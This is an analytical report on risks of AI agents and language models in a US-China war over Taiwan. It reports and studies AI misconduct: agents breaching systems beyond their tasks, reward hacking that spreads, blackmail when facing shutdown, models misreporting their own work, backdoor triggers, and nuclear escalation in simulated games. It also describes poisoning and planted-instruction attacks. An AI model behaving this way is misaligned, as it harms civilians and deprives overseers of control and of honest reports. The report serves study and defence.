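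OpenAI's test ranked the models in the opposite order. Sol tried to attack the security systems around its task in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The two tests offered different opportunities to misbehave, so a good score on one does little to predict the score on the other. In AISI's test, Astra often asked for permission and sometimes took the automated reply, which told it to use its judgment, as approval. A commander who relies on agents to ask first would need people available to answer whenever the agents are running.

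### Hospitals, ports and neutral states

Suppose an American agent is ordered to slow the loading of ferries at a Chinese port. The port's software also handles food and medicine, and it exchanges data with shipping lines in Singapore and South Korea. If the port is well defended, the agent may find an easier way in through one of those companies. Experts who spoke to The Intercept about ECHOTRIBBLE warned that agents could go through civilian networks, such as a water utility's, to reach a target. A Chinese agent sent against the port of Kaohsiung could also go through civilian networks in Taiwan. If the power supply that the port shares with hospitals failed, the hospitals would need their generators, and a blockade would leave them short of fuel.

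Cyber weapons have spread beyond their targets without AI. In 2017, the Russian malware NotPetya, which was aimed at Ukraine, disrupted companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk. NotPetya copied itself without checking whose machine it was on. A well-behaved agent could do less damage because it can check this and leave. In the 2026 cases, however, agents had evidence of whose machines they were on and continued.

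A victim would then have to work out who was responsible. If a hospital network in Malaysia fails during the war, the cause could be an American order, an American agent that strayed from its orders, a Chinese operation meant to look American, or criminals. The US government might not know either. OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare intrusion even though it kept records of its agent's work, whereas ECHOTRIBBLE's agents are meant to erase themselves after a mission. US officials could therefore sincerely deny responsibility and be wrong. China would have little reason to believe a denial, especially if the agent had entered a network linked to China's nuclear forces.

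AISI concluded from its own incident that containment should not rely on a model to stay within its limits. For a military agent, it would therefore help to have technical barriers around networks it may not enter, a fixed stop time, and records that survive the mission. Such records make an operation easier to trace, so planners who value deniability will be tempted to leave them out.

### The defender's case for speed

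The strongest reason to move quickly is that attackers already are. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest Zero Energy run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A headquarters that reviews the night's alarms each morning would respond too late. "We must field defenses that move just as fast", says Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the US Air Force's cyber forces, in ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, says American rules will not stop an enemy from using the same technology.

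This argument is largely right for defence. An agent on the Army's own network has the owner's permission and works within a known boundary, and staff can undo most of its mistakes. There is also plenty of work for agents to do. Pugh puts the detection rate of the Army's AI monitoring system at roughly 90%, so about 200 of every 2,000 automated attacks would get past it. He gave no false-alarm rate, which matters once agents act on the alarms. Chinese hackers could also trigger false alarms on purpose so that agents disconnect the Army's own headquarters. A sensible rule would let agents isolate a single laptop immediately but require human approval before they cut off a command centre.

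The argument is weaker for offensive agents. American agents in Chinese networks might disrupt some attacks at their source, but they would not repair the Army's own systems, and their mistakes could harm people outside the war. Before a war, defensive agents can also gain experience on the networks they would have to protect, whereas an offensive agent would probably not get a full trial against a Chinese military network until the war began.

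## Why a model may pursue the wrong objective in wartime

Most of the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 were competent, but they pursued a test result in ways their operators did not want. Training can produce such an objective even without enemy interference or an obvious mistake by the developers.

### Reward hacking and the coin

Developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a program or a person scores each attempt at a task and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. A model can score well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which is called reward hacking. In an early experiment that CNAS describes, people watched a robot arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The approval-seeking model that ranked ships has the same fault, because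 its score depended on what officers thought of its nominations.

A model can also learn the wrong objective when the scoring is correct. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it with a video game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right.

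A respectable score can make it hard to tell that a model is pursuing the wrong objective. In a later version of the experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59% of levels, while a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%.

Langosco and colleagues expect models to learn a stand-in for the intended goal when the stand-in is simpler or brings rewards more often. For example, if every troop carrier in a model's training data sails beside a warship, the model may learn to look for ships near warships, because that is easier than learning to recognize ships carrying troops. It would find every troop carrier in training but miss any troops China put on unescorted ferries.

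A small change in training can remedy this. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But in a similar maze game, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the goal's position much more widely before the agent stopped relying on location. Developers also have to guess what the model has learned to look for in place of the intended target, which is much harder when the target is "carrying troops" than when it is a coin.

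### Why a better model can do more harm

Improving a model that has the wrong objective can make it better at achieving that objective, whereas improving an unreliable model usually reduces its mistakes. Suppose an American model is meant to find ships carrying troops, but it nominates ships near warships as targets. China notices this and moves its warships next to civilian ferries. Of the 50 ships now near warships, 10 carry troops and 40 are civilian. A weak version of the model that detects half of each group nominates 5 troop carriers and 20 civilian ships, while a version that detects all of them nominates 10 and 40. A model with the correct objective would nominate fewer civilian ships as it improved.

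CNAS adds that errors from a wrong objective tend to compound. An unreliable supply model sends some lorries to the wrong depots, but the mistakes partly cancel out. A model that has learned to maximise the number of deliveries would send lorries to the nearest depots every day, so the most distant units would run out of supplies first.

### Harmful choices under threat

In June 2025 Anthropic researchers gave leading models access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, a model faced shutdown and discovered that an executive was having an affair. According to CNAS, leading models regularly resorted to blackmail.

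*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test with less dramatic scenarios. It ran 35 office scenarios, in fields such as finance and healthcare, 25 times each on ten models. While doing routine tasks, the model came across a threat, such as a planned shutdown or a loss of data access, and an opportunity to respond improperly, for example by deceiving someone or evading a control. The scenarios did not state the threat or the opportunity openly, and they added no time pressure. The researchers also tested versions with the threat, the opportunity or both removed. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of six models took the harmful action.

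| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1 | 6.7 | 18.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The differences between models are more informative than any average. GenAI.mil offers Gemini and Grok, and PLA units have asked for DeepSeek, although the military versions and settings may differ from those tested. Some of the rates may be too high, because another model judged the answers and sometimes misread neutral phrases as malicious.

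A model's size does not reliably predict how it will behave. Zhang and colleagues found that the smaller versions of GPT-5.4 misbehaved more than the full one. But in a blackmail test in *TrustMI* (2026), the larger of two Qwen 3.5 models took the harmful action in 76% of runs when it faced replacement. The smaller one never did, though there were so few runs that its true rate could still be as high as 13%. A buyer would therefore have to test the exact model it planned to field.

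### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking on one task can lead to misconduct on others. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The model could pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it eventually cheated almost every time. It also became more likely to consider blackmail to stop a monitoring system, or to frame a colleague for a securities violation. It showed no such change in runs where it never learned to cheat. The experiment independently confirmed a 2025 Anthropic result. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) cites a related experiment in which GPT-4.1 became misaligned after training on examples of cheating that researchers had screened to remove anything harmful.

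One possible remedy is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. Jose and Stastny's model still cheated when told this, but it did not pick up the other misconduct, perhaps because it no longer associated cheating with breaking rules. Another team saw no measurable benefit from this method in the models it tested.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach a model a favourable view of reward hacking before it learned to cheat, using about 56,000 invented documents. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended that view in debates, but once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Militaries that retrain commercial models on their own data should therefore repeat their behavioural tests afterwards, and not rely on what the model says about its values.

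Cheating can also pass from one agent to another without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which more than 20,000 agents worked on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that an agent could pass only by breaking the rules. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who had seen one still cheated.

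Explicit warnings worked better as long as nobody had accepted the cheat. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did after an honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, though its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 3.6% (95% confidence, by the rule of three).

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming. If the result carries over to military work, agents at a headquarters that share a log of approved nominations could copy one bad shortcut many times. Staff would not find the problem by testing the agents one by one. If they found such a shortcut, they should delete it from the log and post a warning, since marking it as rejected would not be enough.

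### Hidden triggers

The Anthropic models that misbehaved only after a particular cue were hard to detect and repair. According to CNAS, the behaviour survived safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause misbehaviour and train the model against them. The researchers had planted the cue on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often such faults arise by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misalignment so that it appears only after such cues.

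If a blockade left Taiwan with a Chinese open-weight model as its best option, its engineers might never have reason to suspect a hidden trigger, but they couldn't rule one out, even after retraining the model.

### Deception in ordinary use, and GPT-6.1 Astra

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used real ChatGPT conversations to predict how often a model would misbehave after release. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. The study used about 1.3 million conversations in all, and most of the predicted rates of misbehaviour were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

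Williams and colleagues' least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 was the rate of "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, mainly because their test set-up differed from the live system. The behaviour is fairly harmless in itself, but it gives the user a false account of the work. At 100,000 uses a day, a military would get about 35 such accounts daily. Replaying real traffic also looks less like a test to the model than staged exercises do, but no force has traffic from an earlier Taiwan war to replay. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that a sample of a million conversations would probably miss a disaster that happens once in 10 million.

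In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, partly because the model misreported its own work. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools even when that could be unsafe.

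The model had also become better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to stop early. Jain called this a trade-off, since training an agent to overcome obstacles can also teach it to bypass limits. A commander might well want that persistence in a war, and might ask for a model that its developer had withheld from the public.

The press accounts give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to find the cause and train it further with rewards for correct behaviour. By December AISI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but the test measured hacking skill, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI had fixed the fault. Still, it is encouraging that OpenAI found the problem before release and cancelled the launch because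 of it.

### What war adds

CNAS points out that there has been little research into whether military settings make models misbehave more. The argument that they do is mostly an inference from the civilian experiments.

War creates many situations in which a stand-in goal no longer matches the real one, as in the levels where the coin had moved. An enemy who works out what the model responds to can also create such situations deliberately.

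The enemy can also tamper with the model. One method is poisoning, which means corrupting the model's training data. For example, China could publish thousands of ferry photographs with false labels, or photographs that label every ship with a certain painted stripe as civilian. A model trained on the second set might learn to ignore any ship with that stripe. Planted instructions work after training, because a language model receives its orders and the documents it reads as one stream of text. A captured cargo list might contain an instruction for any AI system to treat the listed ships as already inspected. CNAS distinguishes this kind of compromise from misalignment, which can occur without enemy action, but staff may see the same symptoms in both cases.

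Conflicting orders are common in war. An agent told to slow the loading of ferries may learn from staff email that a ceasefire starts at dawn, or that another company's model will replace it. These situations resemble two of the threats in *AM-Bench*, a conflict with the agent's original goal and the agent's replacement. Both tended to produce more harmful choices than the other threats. The Pentagon's change of suppliers in 2026 shows that replacement would be routine.

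Developers have mostly trained their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but military work requires models to withhold information from people without clearance, deceive an enemy and help to use force. A model may apply its civilian training too broadly and refuse a lawful task, or report a secret operation to outsiders because it looks like wrongdoing. If developers train it to deceive the enemy, it may also start to deceive the staff who use it. The experiments on reward hacking make this plausible, though they also suggest that presenting the deception as authorised during training might help. Human officers learn to lie to an enemy and tell the truth to their commander, but CNAS thinks it is significantly harder to align a model when the right behaviour depends on who has authorised it.

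### Trust as the limit on use

CNAS argues that until recently, militaries couldn't give models much important work because the models weren't good enough. As models improve, restricting their access sacrifices more performance, but a military can safely lift a restriction only if it trusts the model. Trust therefore replaces capability as the main limit on use, and the side with models it can rely on gains more than a side whose models are merely powerful.

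The argument is convincing about what forces could safely do, but less convincing about what they will do. A force can remove limits on how it uses AI models without trusting them, and Hegseth's order to accept "imperfect alignment" suggests this could happen. Lack of trust will limit use only if someone with authority treats it as a reason to wait.

CNAS is most worried about two uses where mistakes may be irreversible. A model with strong hacking skills could copy itself to outside computers, where its operators could no longer shut it down. A model that helps build later models could pass its faults on to them. CNAS recommends buying from at least two independent developers and holding exercises in which a red team plays a model working against its operators. These exercises are especially useful because they test the barriers around a model without requiring anyone to know its objectives.

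### The case for less alarm

Many of the experiments are contrived. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that a real model would seldom find a shutdown notice and blackmail material in the same inbox. CNAS also says that misbehaviour in actual use has so far been milder than in experiments. In *AM-Bench*, harmful actions nearly disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat and the opportunity. Much military work, such as translating a manual, involves neither.

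Some newer models also behave much better than their predecessors. The *AM-Bench* rate fell from 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 12.5% for GPT-5.4 to 4.2% for GPT-5.5. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that progress can reverse, but also that developers are looking for the problem.

Other evidence suggests that many failures are closer to accidents. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models on the same questions at least 30 times and divided their error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The researchers therefore expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They used models from 2025 or earlier, and the share of error due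 to variance does not measure how much harm each error does.

Most wartime errors would probably be ordinary ones, which a force can reduce by running the model several times and comparing the answers. This does not reduce errors the model makes consistently. Those errors are rarer, but an enemy can also exploit them, so they deserve attention out of proportion to their number.

### Telling a misaligned model from an unreliable one

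The method Hägele and colleagues used offers a practical first check. Suppose a convoy contains 10 troop carriers. One model answers 5 half the time and 15 the other half, while another always answers 5. Squared error is the sum of squared bias and variance:

- first model: 0² + 25 = 25
- second model: 5² + 0 = 25

The two models are equally inaccurate, but averaging many answers from the first gives 10, while averaging answers from the second still gives 5.

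A consistent error does not prove that the model has the wrong objective. The outdated database entry for the school in Minab would have misled a perfectly aligned model every time. Staff therefore need to vary one thing at a time and see how the answers change.

| Check | Likely result if the model is unreliable | Likely result if its objective is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same case 30 times | Wrong answers vary | The same wrong answer keeps coming back |
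| Correct the database or supply clearer images | Errors fall | Errors mostly remain |
| Remove the warship from the picture and leave the ferry | Little change | The nomination disappears |
| Compare the model's account of its work with the logs | Scattered slips | It leaves out steps it had no permission to take |

Staff can also check whether a model's errors favor one conclusion. Suppose a model has left 10 reports out of its target files, and 9 of them were evidence against an attack. If the model were equally likely to omit evidence for and against attacking, 9 or more of the 10 would be evidence against it only about 1% of the time. Training may have taught the model to seek approval, or someone may have planted instructions in its sources. Staff can test for planted instructions by removing one source at a time and running the cases again.

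The model's written reasoning can help too. Zhang and colleagues checked whether a model had noticed the threat and the opportunity, recognised that acting would be wrong, and explained its choice. If a model does all of this and still acts harmfully, the fault probably lies in its objectives, whereas a model that never noticed the problem may not be capable enough. But written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, so the logs are better evidence.

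All these checks need cases with a known right answer, which may take days to establish in a war. Until then, the headquarters should stop using the model to nominate targets, whatever the fault turns out to be. If the model is only unreliable, the headquarters can resume using it for targeting once staff have reduced its errors. If its objective is wrong, the headquarters should not resume until the developer has retrained the model and testers have tried it on new cases where the stand-in goal and the real goal would lead it to pick different ships.

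## How models could widen or speed up the war

A model's mistake could bring another country or nuclear weapons into the war. Leaders sometimes escalate a conflict, increasing its intensity or scope, because they expect to gain from it. AI adds ways for them to escalate by mistake or faster than they intended.

### Paths from a model to a wider war

The most obvious way a model could widen or speed up the war is by giving bad advice. Suppose a staff asks a model how to respond to a blockade, and it lists strikes on Chinese ports but leaves out a private message to Beijing. That list can influence the decision even if nobody obeys the model, because a commander mostly chooses among the options he is given. An officer who already favours a strike can also keep asking until the model recommends one. If it does so one time in five, he has a 67% chance of getting at least one such answer in five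 tries.

A model can also give leaders a false picture of events. It might report that China is preparing nuclear missiles for launch when the crews are only moving practice rounds. Such a report can be harder to question than advice because it looks like fact, and more reports don't help if they all repeat the same mistaken intercept. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI can amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information during a crisis.

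Machines sometimes do things that no leader ordered. A drone boat might sink the wrong ship, or a cyber agent might enter a network outside its mission. China would see the damage but have to guess whether it was intended. Even if the United States apologized sincerely, Chinese leaders would have to decide within hours whether to believe the apology, while they were losing ships.

Automated systems on the two sides can also react to each other faster than people can follow. Suppose each system answers the other's last move with one that is 10% stronger. The intensity doubles after about seven moves. If officers approve each move and the two sides together make two a day, doubling takes nearly four days. If software makes one move a minute, doubling takes about seven minutes. If each answer were 10% weaker, the exchange would die down just as quickly, so automation can speed up either escalation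 or de-escalation, depending on how the systems respond. No outside body can halt a war the way stock exchanges halt trading when automated selling drives prices down too fast.

Finally, one side may fear that the enemy has broken into its systems. If American officers found Chinese code in a network that carries missile warnings, they could not easily tell whether it was meant to spy on them or to disable the warnings. They might want to use their weapons while they still controlled them. Language models make this fear harder to dispel, since nobody can rule out a hidden trigger in a model. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* expects information about AI capabilities to influence how states manage escalation. Even a false rumour that China had poisoned the American models could do harm.

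All these paths involve human decisions at some point. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war through arms races, miscalculation and machine speed.

### Conventional and nuclear forces that overlap

China's DF-26 missile can reach Guam with either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would want to destroy DF-26 launchers because they threaten ships and air bases. A satellite photograph would probably not show which warhead a launcher carried. If one launcher in ten had a nuclear warhead and American forces hit ten at random, the chance of hitting at least one nuclear missile would be about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). Even if a targeting model identified every launcher correctly, China could conclude that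 the United States was trying to destroy its nuclear arsenal.

Some sensors also serve both conventional and nuclear purposes. American early-warning satellites detect launches of both kinds of missile, so a Chinese attack on them to protect a landing force could also weaken America's warning of a nuclear strike. Chinese radars may serve both purposes too. A model that helps the US Navy find China's attack submarines may also find the submarines that carry its nuclear missiles. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former US officials discuss whether future AI could make the oceans transparent to sensors and what that would mean for nuclear-armed submarines.

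*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the Pentagon's strategy for linking sensors and forces across the services, which includes integrating nuclear command, control and communications. An intruder or a false report in the conventional part of the system might then affect the nuclear part, or the reverse, though the integration would not let a language model launch a missile. Less is public about Chinese command networks. Analysts suspect that some of them serve both conventional and nuclear missile units, so an American cyber agent might damage one of these networks before detecting that nuclear units also relied on it.

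*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, suggests that states are more likely to use AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed if they doubt their nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate. China may feel this pressure more than the United States because it has far fewer warheads, though the growth of its arsenal should reduce the pressure.

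### Games between models

Researchers have mostly studied bad advice from models, because they can test it without access to military systems. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the study that most later work builds on. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes its design. Eight copies of one model each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Rivera's team tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, and ran each one ten times in each of three opening situations, for about 150 games.

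All five models escalated early on, sometimes suddenly. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained with human feedback, escalated most, which is some evidence that ordinary safety training helps. Fujimoto and Benz point out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. They also cite a 2025 study of 12 newer models in which some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

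In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action that did not have to match it. Their 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks, and no model chose any of the eight concessions among the options, even when losing.

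Payne programmed the simulation to occasionally replace a model's chosen action with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents. Some press coverage made the results sound worse by presenting these accidents as the models' choices. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, wrote that models in 86% of the games chose actions that went beyond their own reasoning. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases an accident had pushed GPT-5.2 beyond what it chose. That is only slightly reassuring, because GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a campaign of nuclear strikes in the other.

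### Deadlines, goals and lists of options

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons every time there was a deadline, but in only 17% of games without one. It won six of its eight contests with other models when there was a deadline and lost all four when there wasn't. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

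The result still matters for Taiwan, because an invasion has natural deadlines. A landing force can run out of ammunition in days, and bad weather can close the strait for weeks. Testers who tested a model only in a slow blockade scenario could wrongly conclude that it was always restrained.

Goals may matter as much as deadlines. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear powers. In the first two, the models set their own aims and found a way out of the crisis. In the third, the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. The models in this study wrote their own moves, whereas those in Payne's chose from a list.

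League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't know which difference from Payne's games affected the results. They propose running a single model a few hundred times, varying the goal and the list of options separately, which would be cheap for the Pentagon. The results would still matter even if a stated goal turns out to be the cause, because military staffs almost always give a model a goal.

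Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more weight on training data, which contain far more writing about threats and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation. They also argue, correctly, that games played by models are evidence about models and cannot show how people would behave in a war. This limits what anyone can conclude about Chinese or American leaders from a game in which models play both sides.

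### The same nuclear questions for American and Chinese models

The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), uses single questions instead of games. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave four American and four Chinese models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the wording and which real country was making the decision, and asked every question five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

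The share of answers with a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. DeepSeek, which PLA units have asked suppliers to provide, threatened nuclear force in 20% of its answers. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never chose it.

This figure is lower than Payne's 95% partly because it counts decisions, while his counts games. His games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had a 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 47% of such games would include at least one. Goals, deadlines and pressure from an opponent could account for the rest of the difference.

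The models also differed in how often they contradicted themselves. The table covers the escalation questions.

| Model | Developer's country | Same answer all five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 36% | 20% |
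| ERNIE 4.5 | China | 49% | 17% |
| Qwen3 | China | 37% | 27% |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 25% | 42% |

On average, the American models gave the same answer every time to 51% of questions, and the Chinese models to 36%. But ERNIE was about as consistent as Claude, so a model's country predicts little about how it will behave. Jensen and colleagues do not attribute the differences to the developers' countries. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often, so a consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one.

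When the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points, and the rates for GPT and GLM rose by about 4. Which country the models were advising made a bigger difference. On average, they chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of the difference between countries may reflect real doctrine. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

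Jensen and colleagues asked all their questions in English, which a PLA staff would probably not use. An earlier study they cite found that some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. The researchers also have no answers from human experts to the same questions, so nobody knows whether 8% or 23% is high by comparison.

### Human players

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares models with human experts in a crisis near the Taiwan Strait. In the study, 214 national security experts in 48 teams and three OpenAI models played the same war game, with 80 simulated games for each set-up. A US carrier group meets a large number of Chinese militia boats, and the players first recommend rules for using a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes casualties among the Chinese, and the players have to plan a response.

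The players could choose among 21 actions over the two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models behaved less like the experts. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the new weapon pick targets automatically. These results are too mixed to support the claim, sometimes made in later papers, that the models were more aggressive.

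GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid an escalating crisis. This may be because the first priority was to protect American lives. The models also behaved much the same whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. If military staff asked such a model to predict how a particular Chinese general would react, they could get a confident answer that had little to do with him.

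The researchers told some human teams that the AI weapon was very accurate and others that it was not, and also varied how well trained its crew was. Neither difference had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, the finding suggests that poor test results may not restrain commanders in a crisis.

People can also escalate more than a model. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a scenario in which an American destroyer breaks down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese ships block its rescue. A human team and an unmodified GPT-4 each played a committee of senior US officials handling the crisis. According to NSI, the George Mason University institute that published the report, the people consistently raised the stakes and signalled they were willing to confront China directly, while GPT-4's moves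 were defensive and aimed at limiting the confrontation. This was a single comparison, and another group of people might have been more cautious.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who helped write both the Rivera and Lamparth studies, has run crisis games about AI for several years at Stanford's Hoover Institution, with people playing both sides. The Vox journalist Joshua Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, reports that the military AI in her scenario, set in May 2026, still felt futuristic when she began running the games. He played on one of the teams and thinks real leaders could soon face the decisions his team faced. His account describes how those decisions feel to a player, but one player's experience is not enough to establish how often AI would change the outcome.

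War games with human players also have weaknesses. They are often small. The Heritage Foundation's 2026 game on the thresholds for nuclear first use, for example, had 15 players in two teams. League and Dawson add that games give human players a strong bias towards action, because doing nothing is boring. Real leaders, who would have to live with the results, may be more careful.

None of these studies tests the arrangement most likely in a real war, in which a model advises and people decide. People might reject most of the model's reckless suggestions, but those suggestions might also become more dangerous if a team that already wants to act uses them as support. Researchers could test this by giving a model to half of a large set of expert teams and comparing their decisions with those of the other half.

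### Making models less likely to recommend escalation

Elbaum and Panter tested simple ways to reduce escalation in a version of Rivera's game in which the countries start at peace. They used Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model with little safety training, and ran each variant ten times. They either changed the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, or added fewer than 50 words to the instructions. The table shows the average escalation score per country, with lower scores meaning less escalation.

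| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to plan for unintended enemy responses | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Without any remedy, the countries took about six nuclear actions across the ten games, but they took none when the model had to consider ways to de-escalate first. The remedies cost nothing, and an officer with no technical training could use them.

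Ten runs of one small model are not enough to support Elbaum and Panter's conclusion that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. Their score also ignores whether a country achieved its aims, so it cannot distinguish wise restraint from passivity, and a model that always advised Taiwan to give way would score very well. Payne's games suggest that this matters, because GPT-5.2 reliably showed restraint when there was no deadline and its opponents took advantage of it.

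A headquarters should still use such instructions, after testing them on its own model with realistic goals and deadlines. It could also require the model to offer at least one diplomatic option, and it could show the commander the range of answers from many runs instead of a single recommendation. A reviewer could check the logs to see whether someone repeated a question until he got the answer he wanted.

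Forces need limits outside the model to prevent unintended strikes and fast exchanges between machines, because better instructions will not prevent either. Commanders could require political approval for attacks on missiles and warning systems that may have a nuclear role, and engineers could block agents from networks known to be connected to them. Automated defences could pause for human review after a set number of responses. In the earlier example, where each move was 10% stronger than the last, a pause after five moves would limit the increase to about 61%. People could die during the pause if a real attack were under way, so pausing suits a slow exchange of jamming or hacking much better than defence against incoming missiles.

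### Whether AI could calm a crisis

Supporters of military AI argue that better information should make leaders less jumpy. A 2022 War on the Rocks article on AI and nuclear weapons suggests that software could sift large amounts of conflicting intelligence and spot suspicious movements of missile launchers, giving commanders more time for informed decisions. If a missile warning leaves leaders 20 minutes and staff need 12 to work out what is happening, a model that cuts the analysis to 4 minutes would double the time left to decide, from 8 minutes to 16.

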